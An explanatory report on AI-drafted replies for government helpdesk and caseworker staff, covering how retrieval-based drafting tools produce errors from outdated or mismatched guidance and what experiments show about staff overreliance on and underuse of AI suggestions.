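# AI-suggested replies for government helpdesk staff: errors, human approval, skills and quality control

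## What helpdesk agents do and where an AI draft enters the work

An AI-suggested reply is an answer that a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) drafts for a member of staff, who may send, edit or discard it. Public bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia have begun to test or use such tools, or similar ones, on helpdesks where staff answer questions about taxes, benefits, schools and lost passports. Their appeal is speed, because a draft appears in moments, while searching the manuals can take half an hour. But a fluent draft can be wrong, and much then depends on whether the person who reads it catches the error before it goes out.

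### The work of a helpdesk

Helpdesk agents are people who answer the public's questions for a public body by phone, chat, email or letter. Some organisations call them advisers or caseworkers. Agents handle large numbers of enquiries, mostly by phone. The agency that keeps Britain's driver and vehicle records had 85 teams of telephone advisers in 2015 and answered over 11 million calls and around 800,000 emails a year, according to DVLA (2015).

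People rarely phrase their enquiries in a department's own terms, so the agent must first work out what they are asking. The State Revenue Office in the Australian state of Victoria has 28 revenue lines. Its triage team, which answers calls and routes them to the right colleagues, used to take more than 500 calls a day, Crozier reports in *State Revenue Office Vic expands AI use in its contact centre*. Software now does part of this sorting. Callers to the DVLA say why they are calling, and the phone system plays a recorded message that may settle the matter, or puts them through to an adviser if the answer requires access to a personal record. The calls that reach a person therefore tend to be those a standard message cannot resolve.

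The agent then searches the knowledge base, which holds the guidance, manuals and approved wording that answers are supposed to come from. At California's tax helpdesk, which supports more than 40 programmes, this search can take so long that some callers hang up, according to the State of California's *Call center productivity project*. If the guidance doesn't cover the question or is ambiguous, the agent may ask a more experienced colleague. Finally, the agent answers and records the answer. After a phone call, this note may be the only evidence of what the public body told the caller.

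### Giving information and deciding a case

Explaining a rule is a different job from applying it to someone's claim. An agent can explain which documents a claim needs without deciding the claim. The official who grants or refuses it makes that decision, which the claimant can usually challenge. Mistakes matter in explanations too, as an example about income shows.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) studied questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. In their example, a client asks a caseworker which kinds of income she has to report. Suppose the client has received a cash gift from a relative. The gift counts as income, but a language model will occasionally produce the answer that she doesn't have to report it. If the caseworker passes that on, the client leaves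 the gift off her form, an eligibility worker at the agency calculates her benefit from incomplete figures, and the household receives too much.

The household then owes the money back. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Claims against households* (2011), overpaid SNAP benefits are a federal debt. North Carolina's manual for its staff, NCDHHS's *FNS 810 Agency Error (AE) Claims* (2017), applies this even to overpayments the agency caused: "The issue is not who made the mistake, but rather who used the benefits." Every adult in the household at the time is liable. A household can ask for a hearing about the amount, or to show that it has already paid, but not on the ground that the agency made the mistake.

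Wrong information can also lead to underpayment. Older and disabled SNAP claimants can deduct the cost of travel to medical appointments, and a claimant who is told that she cannot will receive less than she is owed, with no letter to alert her. Under the North Carolina manual, staff go back six years to recover overpayments but only twelve months to restore benefits that a household should have received.

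British rules on repaying overpayments vary by benefit. Under the Department for Work and Pensions' staff guidance, *Overpayments*, any overpayment of Universal Credit (the main benefit for people of working age) is recoverable, even if official error was the only cause. According to MoneySavingExpert, official error includes incorrect advice about filling in a form, and claimants of some other benefits, such as Carer's Allowance, do not have to repay overpayments caused by official error. A Universal Credit claimant can ask the department to waive recovery, but according to Turn2us' *Overpayments under the Universal Credit system*, it seldom agrees and a refusal cannot be appealed. If officials decide that the claimant's negligence caused the error, they may add a £50 penalty. A claimant who acted on a wrong answer given by phone may therefore need the agent's note to show that an agent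 gave it.

Carer's Allowance shows how many people one unclear rule about income can affect. The benefit goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for a disabled person, and a carer who earns a penny over the weekly limit loses the whole week's payment, £83.30 in 2025–26. Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, found that carers with fluctuating earnings had no way of knowing what to report and when, and that the Department for Work and Pensions' 2020 operational guidance was inconsistent with the regulations. About 86,900 people had outstanding debts because they had earned more than the limit. The government has since begun to review over 200,000 cases and expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers, according to the department's *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*. The fault lay in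 the guidance, not in an AI tool, but a tool that followed that guidance would have repeated the fault in every draft, and an agent who checked the draft against the guidance would have found nothing wrong.

### From stock paragraphs to drafted answers

Helpdesks used ready-made text long before language models. Staff who answer letters keep stock paragraphs, which British departments call "standard lines", and paste in whichever seems closest to the question. This keeps the wording consistent, but the reply may not answer the question. A former civil servant, writing for the consultancy Public Digital (2026), recalls junior staff reaching a point where they stop really trying to answer the correspondent and follow the template to get the job done. The only performance measure in the Cabinet Office's annual correspondence data is how quickly departments reply, so a prompt reply counts as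 a success even if it misses the question.

Later tools helped staff sort messages and find information. *Email Triage* (Cartwright, 2016) describes how the Foreign Office was working in 2016 on ways to steer people who emailed its consulates towards the right pages of the government website. FCDO's *Correspondence Triage*, a more recent system, sorts incoming letters and looks up earlier replies that may be relevant. Apolitical's *Consular Digital Triage* explains that the department also uses a language model to match about 100,000 written consular enquiries a year to templates that staff have already approved. The model can pick the wrong template, but it does not write the text.

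Drafting tools address the question as the person put it, but in sentences that nobody has approved in advance. In the UK, the Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter* writes email replies from the department's own briefing packs. The department told Schools Week that the tool would support some public correspondence from early 2026 (*DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails*). Caddy, an assistant from the UK government's Incubator for AI, sends each suggested answer to a supervisor, who must approve it before the adviser sees it (*Introducing Caddy*). California's tax department has been testing tools that search its guidance and propose a response while the agent is dealing with the taxpayer. In Victoria, the State Revenue Office uses a commercial product, Genesys Copilot, to show phone agents relevant information and to write the summary after the call.

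Two American projects aim to help staff with benefit rules. Nava, which builds technology for government programmes, made a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions about the rules and cites its sources. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe its trial in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. In May 2026 the nonprofit Code for America said it would work with the AI company Anthropic on tools to help government eligibility staff interpret SNAP rules, according to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026).

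GOV.UK Chat, which the British government added to its app in 2026, differs from tools that draft replies for helpdesk agents. It answers the public directly, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*.

### The path of a draft answer

A suggested reply follows much the same path in every product. The agent pastes or types the question into the tool, or the tool picks it up from the conversation. The system retrieves passages that seem relevant from the knowledge base, and a language model uses them to write a draft. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. At the approval step, a person accepts, edits or rejects the draft. The answer then goes to the member of the public. The organisation may later check a sample of the answers sent.

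Either the agent handling the enquiry approves the draft (self-approval), as at the Department for Education, or a more experienced colleague does (supervisor approval), as with Caddy. Self-approval is cheaper, but it leaves the check to someone who may have consulted the tool because they did not know the answer.

How thoroughly an agent can check a draft before approving it also depends on the channel. An agent replying by email can open the source document, rewrite a paragraph, leave the draft for an hour or show it to a colleague. Under the Department for Education's procedure, the agent also looks at the accepted text a second time when copying it into a new email. On the phone, the agent reads the screen while the caller waits and begins to speak within seconds, which leaves almost no time to judge the draft. The caller hears only the agent's paraphrase, so a reviewer who later compares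 the draft with the guidance may be checking words that nobody spoke. Chat lies in between, because the agent can edit the text but the other person is waiting for a reply. Calls heavily outnumber emails, so evidence about carefully edited emails covers only the smaller part of helpdesk work.

A person approving AI drafts can make two opposite errors. Overreliance, which psychologists also call automation bias, means following a wrong suggestion that one would have avoided without it. In the cash gift example, a caseworker who knew that gifts count as income but deferred to the draft has overrelied on it. A caseworker who would have got the answer wrong anyway has not, although the client is no better off. Nobody can therefore establish overreliance from a single enquiry, because it requires a comparison with what staff would have answered unaided. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring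 a correct suggestion and answering wrongly. It attracts less attention, perhaps because the mistake looks like an ordinary human one.

Deskilling happens more slowly, and means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work that would have exercised it. An agent who no longer searches the manuals may over time become worse at spotting drafts that contradict them, and a test that lasts an afternoon cannot detect this decline.

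### What the evidence comes from

Government helpdesks have published little about how these tools perform. Most of what exists is transparency records, project pages and press releases that explain how a tool works and what its owners hope to gain. In one such record, the Department for Education said it expected drafting time to fall from about 30 minutes to one minute, but also that the tool had not yet entered user testing. These documents are good evidence of how a department has designed its approval step, but weak evidence of whether staff catch errors.

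The closest experimental evidence comes from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Between May and July 2025, Gosciak and colleagues asked each of 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. A control group of 31 answered unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so they could separate overreliance from ordinary mistakes.

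The task in the experiment resembles a helpdesk agent's, since both involve judging a written suggestion about a rule. These caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, but they help clients with a dozen or more programmes, and only 4% described themselves as very familiar with the material in the test. Eligibility workers in government agencies have more training on SNAP and fewer programmes to master, so they might well catch more of the wrong suggestions. But nobody in the experiment had a caller on the line, and an agent under that pressure might catch fewer. The experiment does not show which effect is larger.

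Nava's pilot was closer to ordinary work. For 14 weeks, 61 caseworkers in six organisations in Los Angeles County could use the chatbot while talking to real clients. Only about 65% of those with access used it, and they submitted an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about how reading drafts all day affects someone.

Two other groups, doctors and private customer support agents, are further from government but have used suggested replies in large numbers. Doctors who answer patients' written messages have far longer training than most helpdesk agents, and their mistakes can injure someone. Their experience applies more to email than to phone calls because they reply in writing. Private customer support agents are closer to government contact centre staff in pace and length of training. Their mistakes are usually simpler to remedy,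 though, because a company can choose to honour a wrong promise or give a refund, whereas a benefits agency may have to recover money it paid in error.

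## How a draft answer is produced and how it goes wrong

The UK Department for Education is piloting a tool called the Correspondence Drafter to help answer emails from the public, and has published a fairly detailed account of its parts. The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches for relevant passages and then uses them to write a reply. Either step can go wrong even when the other works correctly.

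### From briefing pack to draft

The tool's sources are briefing packs, documents of 20 to 200 pages in which policy teams set out the department's standard lines on a subject such as school admissions. The Department for Education was using four packs when it wrote its transparency record and plans to expand to about 400. The department describes the tool as "trained on" these documents, but the language model in a RAG system only receives a few passages with each question and retains nothing from them afterwards. Staff can therefore correct the tool by replacing a document, but the tool will keep using any document that nobody replaces.

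Before anyone can search the packs, an embedding model (here OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002) converts their text into vectors. A vector is a list of numbers, 1,536 in this case, that records roughly what a passage is about. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, much as places close together on a map have similar coordinates. For example, the vectors for "We missed the deadline" and "late applications" are close together even though the phrases have no words in common. Systems of this kind usually split a long document into short passages before converting it, because one vector for a 200-page pack would be too vague to match a specific question.

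The agent pastes the body of the email into the tool, which turns the text into a vector too and compares it with the stored passages. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats vectors as arrows and scores two of them by the angle between them. The score is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The tool then sends the best-scoring passages and the email to OpenAI's model GPT-4o.

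GPT-4o then builds the reply piece by piece, at each step picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Including the passages in its input makes wording from the pack much more likely, but other wording remains possible. The reply appears on screen as an email. The agent can change its tone or intended audience and add background in a box for "contextual information".

If an enquiry is unrelated to the subjects in the packs, the tool returns the fixed message "Sorry this information is not available within the briefing pack". This rule is useful because language models seldom decline to answer on their own. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) put questions about British government services to 11 models. None declined more than 1.4% of the questions when it had no example answers to follow.

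But the trigger the department describes depends on the topic. An email about school admissions is on topic even if the admissions pack doesn't answer it, so the model may still draft a reply from the nearest passages. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls this an abstention failure. The department has compared the tool's drafts with expected answers but has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell how often the message appears when it should.

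### Choosing from approved answers

The Foreign Office avoided invented text by using a tool that only picks approved templates to answer British nationals who need help abroad. This is the system that Apolitical describes, although its transparency record is called "Consular Digital Triage - Written Enquiries LLM" (large language model), which could suggest that it drafts replies. The record is one of several that the government announced in December 2024 in *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions*.

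*The future of Artificial Intelligence in government is trust-first* (Sykes, 2025) describes the steps from the supplier's side. The tool restates the question in plain English so that the user can confirm it, then shows the approved answer. If the answer doesn't help, the user can rephrase the question or go to a person. In *UK bets big on AI-driven diplomatic services*, one of the tool's designers told Cavanaugh that the team gave up generated text because of hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis), possible harm to citizens, and messages written to trick the model into embarrassing replies.

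The Foreign Office's tool also has no agent to catch mistakes. Falconer (2025), a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in *Diplomatic Service* that British nationals receive responses online within seconds. The Department for Education can risk letting its tool draft freely only because a member of staff reads each draft, so safety depends heavily on how well staff read them.

The Foreign Office's other tool, Correspondence Triage, gives an idea of how often a model can choose wrongly. It handles about 30,500 emails a month. One of its models decides whether to forward an email, log it for normal handling, or send a standard reply, and which reply to send. The Foreign Office puts that model's accuracy at about 60%, up from about 34% for the one it replaced. Staff can overrule it. (Cavanaugh's article uses the same name for the consular tool, which is a separate system.)

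The designer of the consular tool gave Cavanaugh a much higher figure of 95% correct, but this covers only people who contacted staff after seeing a suggestion. It leaves out anyone who accepted a wrong answer and never called. Sykes reports that written enquiries fell by 80% in three months, but some of that fall could be due to people giving up.

Free drafting works better for enquiries that no template fits. If a parent asks about a late application and a disabled child's transport in the same email, a tool that picks one template will leave one question unanswered.

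### One enquiry and six kinds of error

Suppose a mother writes to the department: "My daughter starts primary school in September. We're moving house on 1 March, after the deadline. Will our application count as late?" The current briefing pack contains two relevant rules, both invented for this example. Applications that arrive after 15 January are late, and councils consider them after all the others. But if a family moves into another council's area after the deadline, its application counts as on time if it sends proof of the new address by 31 March. A good reply explains both rules and asks whether the new home is in another council's area.

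**Misread question.** The email mentions a move and a school, so the system may treat it as a question about changing schools mid-year. The draft then explains transfers, perhaps accurately, but doesn't answer the question. This is more likely when the question is buried in a long story, as it often is in emails from the public. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE*, by dxw, describes a separate three-month experiment with AI assistants for staff at the same department. It found that users may have to edit incoming queries before an assistant can handle them.

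**Wrong passage.** The pack also has a section on late applications to secondary schools, where the deadline is 31 October. Its wording is almost the same, so its vector is close to that of the email, and the model writes that the deadline was 31 October, which matches its source exactly. This risk may grow with the number of documents. dxw found that assistants gave less useful answers when their sources covered many parts of a complex subject. The Correspondence Drafter is due to go from four packs to about 400, so the search will have many more passages to choose from for each question unless it covers only one subject at a time.

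The search may find an outdated source, such as last year's pack, which required proof of address by 28 February. The mother would then read that she will miss the deadline by a day, when she actually has a month.

Every sentence in the draft is true, but it misleads her by **omitting an exception**. It says only that applications after 15 January are late. Splitting the source text into passages may have separated the exception from the rule, or the model may have dropped it while condensing. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that incomplete answers were a common fault in GOV.UK Chat, the British government's public assistant. Asking for a shorter draft could make the problem worse. When Majithia and colleagues gave models three sample answers to imitate, six of the models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower for accuracy.

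**Unsupported statement.** The draft adds that a tenancy agreement is acceptable as proof of address, but the pack contains nothing about this. The model may have made it up or drawn on its training data instead of the passages. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* lists these as separate errors. Many councils may accept a tenancy agreement, but nobody at the department has approved the sentence. If this family's council requires something else, the mother could bring the wrong document and miss the deadline.

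**A draft can apply a correct rule to someone it doesn't cover.** The draft states the exception accurately and assures the mother that her application will count as on time. But the exception doesn't cover her, because she is moving two streets away, within the same council's area. She didn't mention this because she had no reason to think it mattered.

The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation that took part in the CitizenQuery study, found examples of this last error. One model gave a small charity the standard deadline for a personal tax return without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines which return is due and when. The same model told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. GOV.UK Chat now asks the user a question when an enquiry is ambiguous. A tool that drafts emails cannot ask the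 user immediately, but it could put the question in the draft or alert the agent to the missing fact.

An agent who checks the draft against the pack will find no tenancy agreement in the pack, and may notice the exception if they read past the first rule. The 28 February deadline would look correct if the old pack is on screen. The agent would not learn from this check where the family is moving, because that information is in neither the pack nor the email.

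### Why old documents are a particular problem

The Department for Education's record, published on 16 December 2025, lists some packs that were already old. The data for "training, validation and testing" include a pack on period products from October 2022 and one on English from August 2023. A separate list of source data includes packs on apprenticeships and pupil behaviour from April and June 2025, one on free schools from June 2024, and an undated one on admissions. The department does not explain whether the 2022 and 2023 packs ever supplied text for replies or were used only for tests.

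The newer list may also contain outdated material. Its free schools pack dates from the month before the July 2024 general election, which brought in a new government. The pack could still be correct, since some standard lines stay valid for years. But the department says only that policy teams maintain the files, and doesn't mention expiry dates or a review schedule.

The tool's main protection against invention is that the model draws only on the packs. This does not ensure that the text is still true, and it may even increase the damage from an old document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) describes an experiment with 317 reversals of official positions in medicine, law, software and platform policy. The researchers gave models an outdated document on questions the models had answered correctly without it. Llama, an open model from Meta, switched to the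 wrong answer in 30% of cases, and Qwen, from Alibaba, in 37%. When the instructions told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

The department's restriction resembles that last instruction. GPT-4o may be more or less easily misled than Llama or Qwen, so the percentages don't apply directly to it. Lifting the restriction wouldn't help, because the model would then fall back on training data, which also goes out of date and which no policy team has checked. Ahmed and colleagues found that models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, which suggests that effort is best directed at keeping the documents up to date.

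Similarity search does little to keep out old versions of a policy. When a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions score almost the same against a question about it, according to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). If the search returns both, the model has to choose between them. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly handled 74.2% of cases in a category that combined outdated sources with misinformation.

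*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that VersionRAG, a system that keeps track of document versions, answered 90% of questions correctly on a test about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG. A helpdesk can get some of the same benefit more simply by removing the old pack from the search on the day the new one takes effect. Because the 400 packs are spread across many policy teams, a named person needs to be responsible for doing this.

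### What the department's safeguards cover

The Department for Education rates the overall risk of the Correspondence Drafter as low and names two risks, hallucination and human reliance on the tool. Its stated mitigation for reliance is that "all information that the policy document is trained on is public domain." It adds that staff can return to the manual process if they cannot access the tool.

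Using public sources makes a draft unlikely to leak anything confidential, and a manual fallback keeps replies going out during a technical failure. Neither addresses the risk of overreliance, where the tool works, the draft looks right, and the agent sends it without a proper check. The department also mentions the person who checks the output when it describes this risk, but overreliance weakens that person's check.

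The record also says that staff will receive guidance on what the tool can and cannot do, and that the department plans to ask drafting teams to assess the accuracy of its output. These steps are sensible, but the department does not describe any links from a draft to the passages it is based on. Without them, an agent who wants to check a sentence must search the pack by hand, which is the work the tool is meant to remove.

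### How accurate the answers are

Three recent tests scored AI answers to questions about government services. None included staff using the answers, so the results indicate how many faulty drafts might reach an agent but not how many the agent would stop. The tests also used different scoring methods, so a higher percentage in one does not mean that its system is better than another's.

GOV.UK Chat is the closest in design to the Correspondence Drafter, because it answers only from published government guidance. The Government Digital Service, which built it, reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, so some of the remaining 10% will be incomplete rather than false.

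GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the answers it gives, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. The department projects that the Correspondence Drafter would handle about 800 enquiries a month. If it matched GOV.UK Chat's accuracy, staff would have about 80 faulty drafts a month to find.

Majithia and colleagues tested language models without any search, so their results show how well models answer without seeing any documents. Their dataset contains 22,066 questions and answers generated from the GOV.UK website. They tested most models on 7,355 of the questions and OpenAI's ChatGPT models on 500. Their scoring method splits each answer into separate claims, then combines the share of those claims that the reference answer supports with the share of the reference answer's facts that the model's answer covers.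 An answer that does well on only one of these measures gets a low score.

When the models had no examples to follow, their average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. GPT-4o, the model behind the Correspondence Drafter, averaged 0.79 but had a median of 0.93, because most of its answers were good and a minority were very bad. In one of the Open Data Institute's examples of a bad answer, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Occasional very bad drafts may be harder for an agent to deal with than consistently mediocre ones, because they can appear without warning after many good ones.

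A draft with a serious omission can also score high on this scale. If the reference answer has ten facts and a draft gives nine of them correctly, the draft scores 0.95. In the school example, the missing fact could be the exception that decides whether the mother's application is late.

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests AI models on 459 scenarios about SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Published scores use 230 of them. Policy experts set about seven criteria for a good answer to each scenario, and a model's score is the share of all criteria it meets. In October 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 76.93%. An answer can meet six criteria and fail the most important one, so this score is not the share of clients who would get a fully correct answer. An AI judge marks the answers, and it agreed with human experts on 80.6% of a sample.

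Vals AI also tested whether web search and conversation improve the answers. The models averaged 28.2% with a single question and no web search, 32.7% with web search alone, 52.7% with only a conversation with a simulated client, and 58.4% with both. Vals AI concludes that models do better when they ask questions as a caseworker would. But in the sample conversation it published, the simulated client does most of the asking, with five sets of follow-up questions, so some of the gain may come from persistent clients. A tool that drafts a reply from one pasted email works under conditions closer to the single-question test.

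The models did worst where the answer depended on the practice of a state, county or local office, where the rules had changed recently, or where several rules interacted. In the sample conversation, the client asks how long unspent benefits stay on a payment card in Missouri after eligibility ends. The state removes them 274 days after it issued them, whether or not the client uses the card. The model found that federal rules allow two methods of removing benefits but could not determine which one Missouri uses, because the state's policy memos are password-protected. Its reply included this uncertainty and advised the client to plan for the stricter method.

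A helpdesk inside the Missouri agency could give its drafting tool those memos, so the benchmark may understate how well a tool with access to internal manuals would perform. Vals AI recommends that states build such tools, but it tested only general-purpose models with access to the open web.

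## Whether staff notice when a suggestion is wrong

Faulty drafts harm the public only if an agent lets them through. The best evidence on how many might get through comes from an experiment by Gosciak and colleagues with nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles. The caseworkers seldom noticed when a suggestion was wrong, and in those cases they gave the right answer less than one time in five. They also passed over many correct suggestions.

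### How the test worked

Gosciak and colleagues based their questions on a US Department of Agriculture dataset of errors that reviewers find in state agencies' SNAP cases. They picked common errors that agency staff had made between 2017 and 2022, used GPT-4 to turn them into short scenarios, and asked professional SNAP auditors to revise the wording and confirm the answers. This produced 770 questions, of which they used 89, in four overlapping sets of 45. In one question, a client over 60 who receives Social Security wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, and the caseworker has to choose the right reply from a short list.

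The suggestions came from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, using the instructions Nava had written for its own chatbot. The researchers asked the models each question several times at different settings, and some questions got both right and wrong replies. They and the SNAP experts then chose the most helpful right reply to each question and, for 35 of the questions, the most plausible wrong one. A real tool also makes obvious errors, so staff might catch a larger share of errors in ordinary work than these caseworkers did.

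Each of the 94 caseworkers who saw suggestions used one of ten versions of the tool. The worst version was wrong on 21 of the 45 questions (53% accuracy), and the best was never wrong. The researchers asked everyone not to look anything up. This kept outside sources from affecting the comparison, but it also removed a check that staff would normally make, since more than 60% of the caseworkers said they used Google at least once a day.

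### The overall gain

The control group, which saw no suggestions, answered 49% of the questions correctly. The questions were deliberately difficult, and guessing would have produced 20% to 25%. Even the least accurate versions of the tool, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the average to 57%. Caseworkers averaged 73% with versions that were 80% to 93% right, and 76% with versions that were 96% to 100% right.

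Caseworkers who saw suggestions scored 70% overall, about 21 percentage points more than the control group. Chen and colleagues, whose evaluation of Nava's chatbot includes this experiment, say that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40%. This makes sense only as a relative figure, since a gain of 21 points on a base of 49% is an improvement of about 44%, and even the group with the best suggestions gained only 27 points. Percentage points are more useful to a manager. Out of 100 questions like these, caseworkers with suggestions answered about 21 more correctly than the control group and still got about 30 wrong.

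### What a wrong suggestion did

These averages combine results for right and wrong suggestions. To separate the two, Gosciak and colleagues looked only at the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. They sorted these questions into easy, medium and hard by how well the control group did on them. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
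|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

With a wrong suggestion in front of them, caseworkers did slightly worse than someone choosing at random. But most of their wrong answers were not overreliance. Out of 100 answers given beside a wrong suggestion, about 81 were wrong, and the control group's results suggest that about 62 would have been wrong anyway. The suggestion itself accounts for the remaining 19 or 20. (Gosciak and colleagues put the loss at 18 points in their text, but their own percentages give 19.5.)

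On easy questions, by contrast, about 70 answers in 100 were wrong when staff saw a wrong suggestion. Only 25 would have been wrong without it, so overreliance accounts for the other 45. Wrong suggestions did the most damage where staff were most likely to know the answer. A helpdesk manager might expect the opposite, since an agent who knows a rule should be able to see that a draft contradicts it.

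On hard questions, participants had little knowledge for a wrong suggestion to override. The control group scored 22%, about what guessing would produce, and a wrong suggestion could lower that score by only nine points.

Caseworkers did especially badly when the answer depended on the client's circumstances, as in the school admissions example, where the draft applies a correct rule to a family it doesn't cover. Similarly, a client under 60 with no disability cannot claim the travel deduction. The control group got 33% of such questions right, while caseworkers got 68% right with a correct suggestion and 7% with a wrong one. These percentages are rough because only four questions in each set were of this kind, but a wrong draft of this sort is hard to spot because the rule it states is real.

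The test format could have biased these results in either direction. The right answer was always among the options on screen, which could have prompted caseworkers to notice a wrong suggestion, and a draft email has no such prompt. But caseworkers who distrusted a suggestion had to choose another answer immediately, while a helpdesk agent can hold back the draft and ask a colleague. The experiment could not count this response, although it also keeps the error from reaching the public.

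### Why caseworkers didn't notice

After the test, the researchers asked caseworkers what share of the suggestions they thought had been correct. The average estimate was 76%, but caseworkers' estimates were almost unrelated to the actual accuracy of the suggestions they had seen (the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A correlation is harder to detect when most people have seen similar accuracy, and more than half of the caseworkers had used a tool that was at least 96% accurate. But a quarter had used a tool that was wrong on at least 12 of the 45 questions, and they didn't rate it noticeably lower.

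Years of experience made little difference to how well caseworkers did with the tool, and habit seems to have mattered more. A caseworker who had agreed with earlier suggestions 10 percentage points more often was about 7 points more likely to agree with the next one. The rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad versions of the tool, or between the start and the end of the test. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that agreement depended mainly on a person's general willingness to agree.

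Caseworkers who believed that the tool was more accurate scored higher, even after the researchers allowed for its actual accuracy. Anyone planning staff training could misread this as showing that confidence in the tool improves judgement. Unaided caseworkers got about half of the questions right, and even the worst version of the tool was right slightly more often, so people who followed every suggestion without thinking would have scored at least as well as the control group. An eligibility worker who gets 90% right unaided would make more mistakes by doing the same with a mediocre tool.

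### Correct suggestions that went unused

The opposite error, underreliance, was also common. On the 35 questions in the table, caseworkers gave a wrong answer 27% of the time even when the suggestion was correct. Caseworkers whose tool was never wrong averaged 65% accuracy on hard questions, compared with 22% in the control group, but they could have scored 100% by accepting every suggestion.

Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", meaning that staff accuracy levels off below the accuracy of the available help. Based on the group sizes, caseworkers who followed every suggestion would have scored about 63% with the least accurate tools, 87% with the middle group and 98% with the best. Their actual scores were 57%, 73% and 76%, so the gap widened from about 6 points to about 22 as the tools improved.

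The data fit a steady rise in caseworker accuracy about as well as a "plateau", beyond which caseworkers stop benefiting from a better tool. The steady rise is the simpler explanation. If caseworkers reject roughly the same share of suggestions however good the tool is, their accuracy will keep rising, but more slowly than the tool's, so the gap will widen. Overall, each extra point of tool accuracy went with about 0.6 points of caseworker accuracy. The rise from 73% to 76% at the top is smaller than that rate would predict, but the middle group had only 17 people, too few to tell a real ceiling from chance. Improving a tool from 90% to 98% accuracy would add four or five points to caseworker accuracy if the rise is steady, but the money would be largely wasted if there is a real ceiling.

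Gosciak and colleagues think that caseworkers rejected good suggestions because they lacked trust in the tool and couldn't judge its quality. Inattention explains very little of this. Although 37% of people failed a test question that told them to select a particular odd answer, those who passed did about as well with correct suggestions (73.2%) as the whole group did (72.9%).

Caseworkers said they had used about 70% of the suggestions, close to the share they believed to be correct. Rejecting the rest only helps if they can tell which suggestions are wrong. If they cannot, they would do best to follow every suggestion when the tool is right more often than they are, and none when it is right less often.

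### Doctors who edited the draft and left the error in

Doctors who use AI to answer patients' messages see a complete draft and can rewrite it. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area each review 18 AI drafts, four of which contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

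The 20 doctors in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* missed an average of two thirds of the four flawed drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four, and only five dealt with the warning signs in a case involving a child.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors, or seven to nine people, sent each flawed draft unchanged. But 13 to 15 doctors failed to correct each error, according to the medical reference service Epocrates. So at least four doctors per draft edited the text but left the error in, perhaps softening the tone or adding a greeting. An organisation that counts edited drafts as properly checked would have missed these errors.

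The doctors caught about a third of the errors and the caseworkers under a fifth, but this doesn't show that doctors are better at spotting errors. The errors were of different kinds, and doctors could consider a whole message while caseworkers had to pick from a list. Biro and colleagues also had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their replies without drafts. Some of the 20 doctors might have missed the child's symptoms even without a draft, so the two thirds of errors that doctors missed may not all be due to overreliance.

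Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use, although all but one had just sent at least one reply containing an error. The researchers suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less watchful, since people tend to relax as a system proves reliable. This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because every doctor saw the same mix of sound and flawed drafts. Gosciak and colleagues did vary the mix and found no significant change in how often people agreed.

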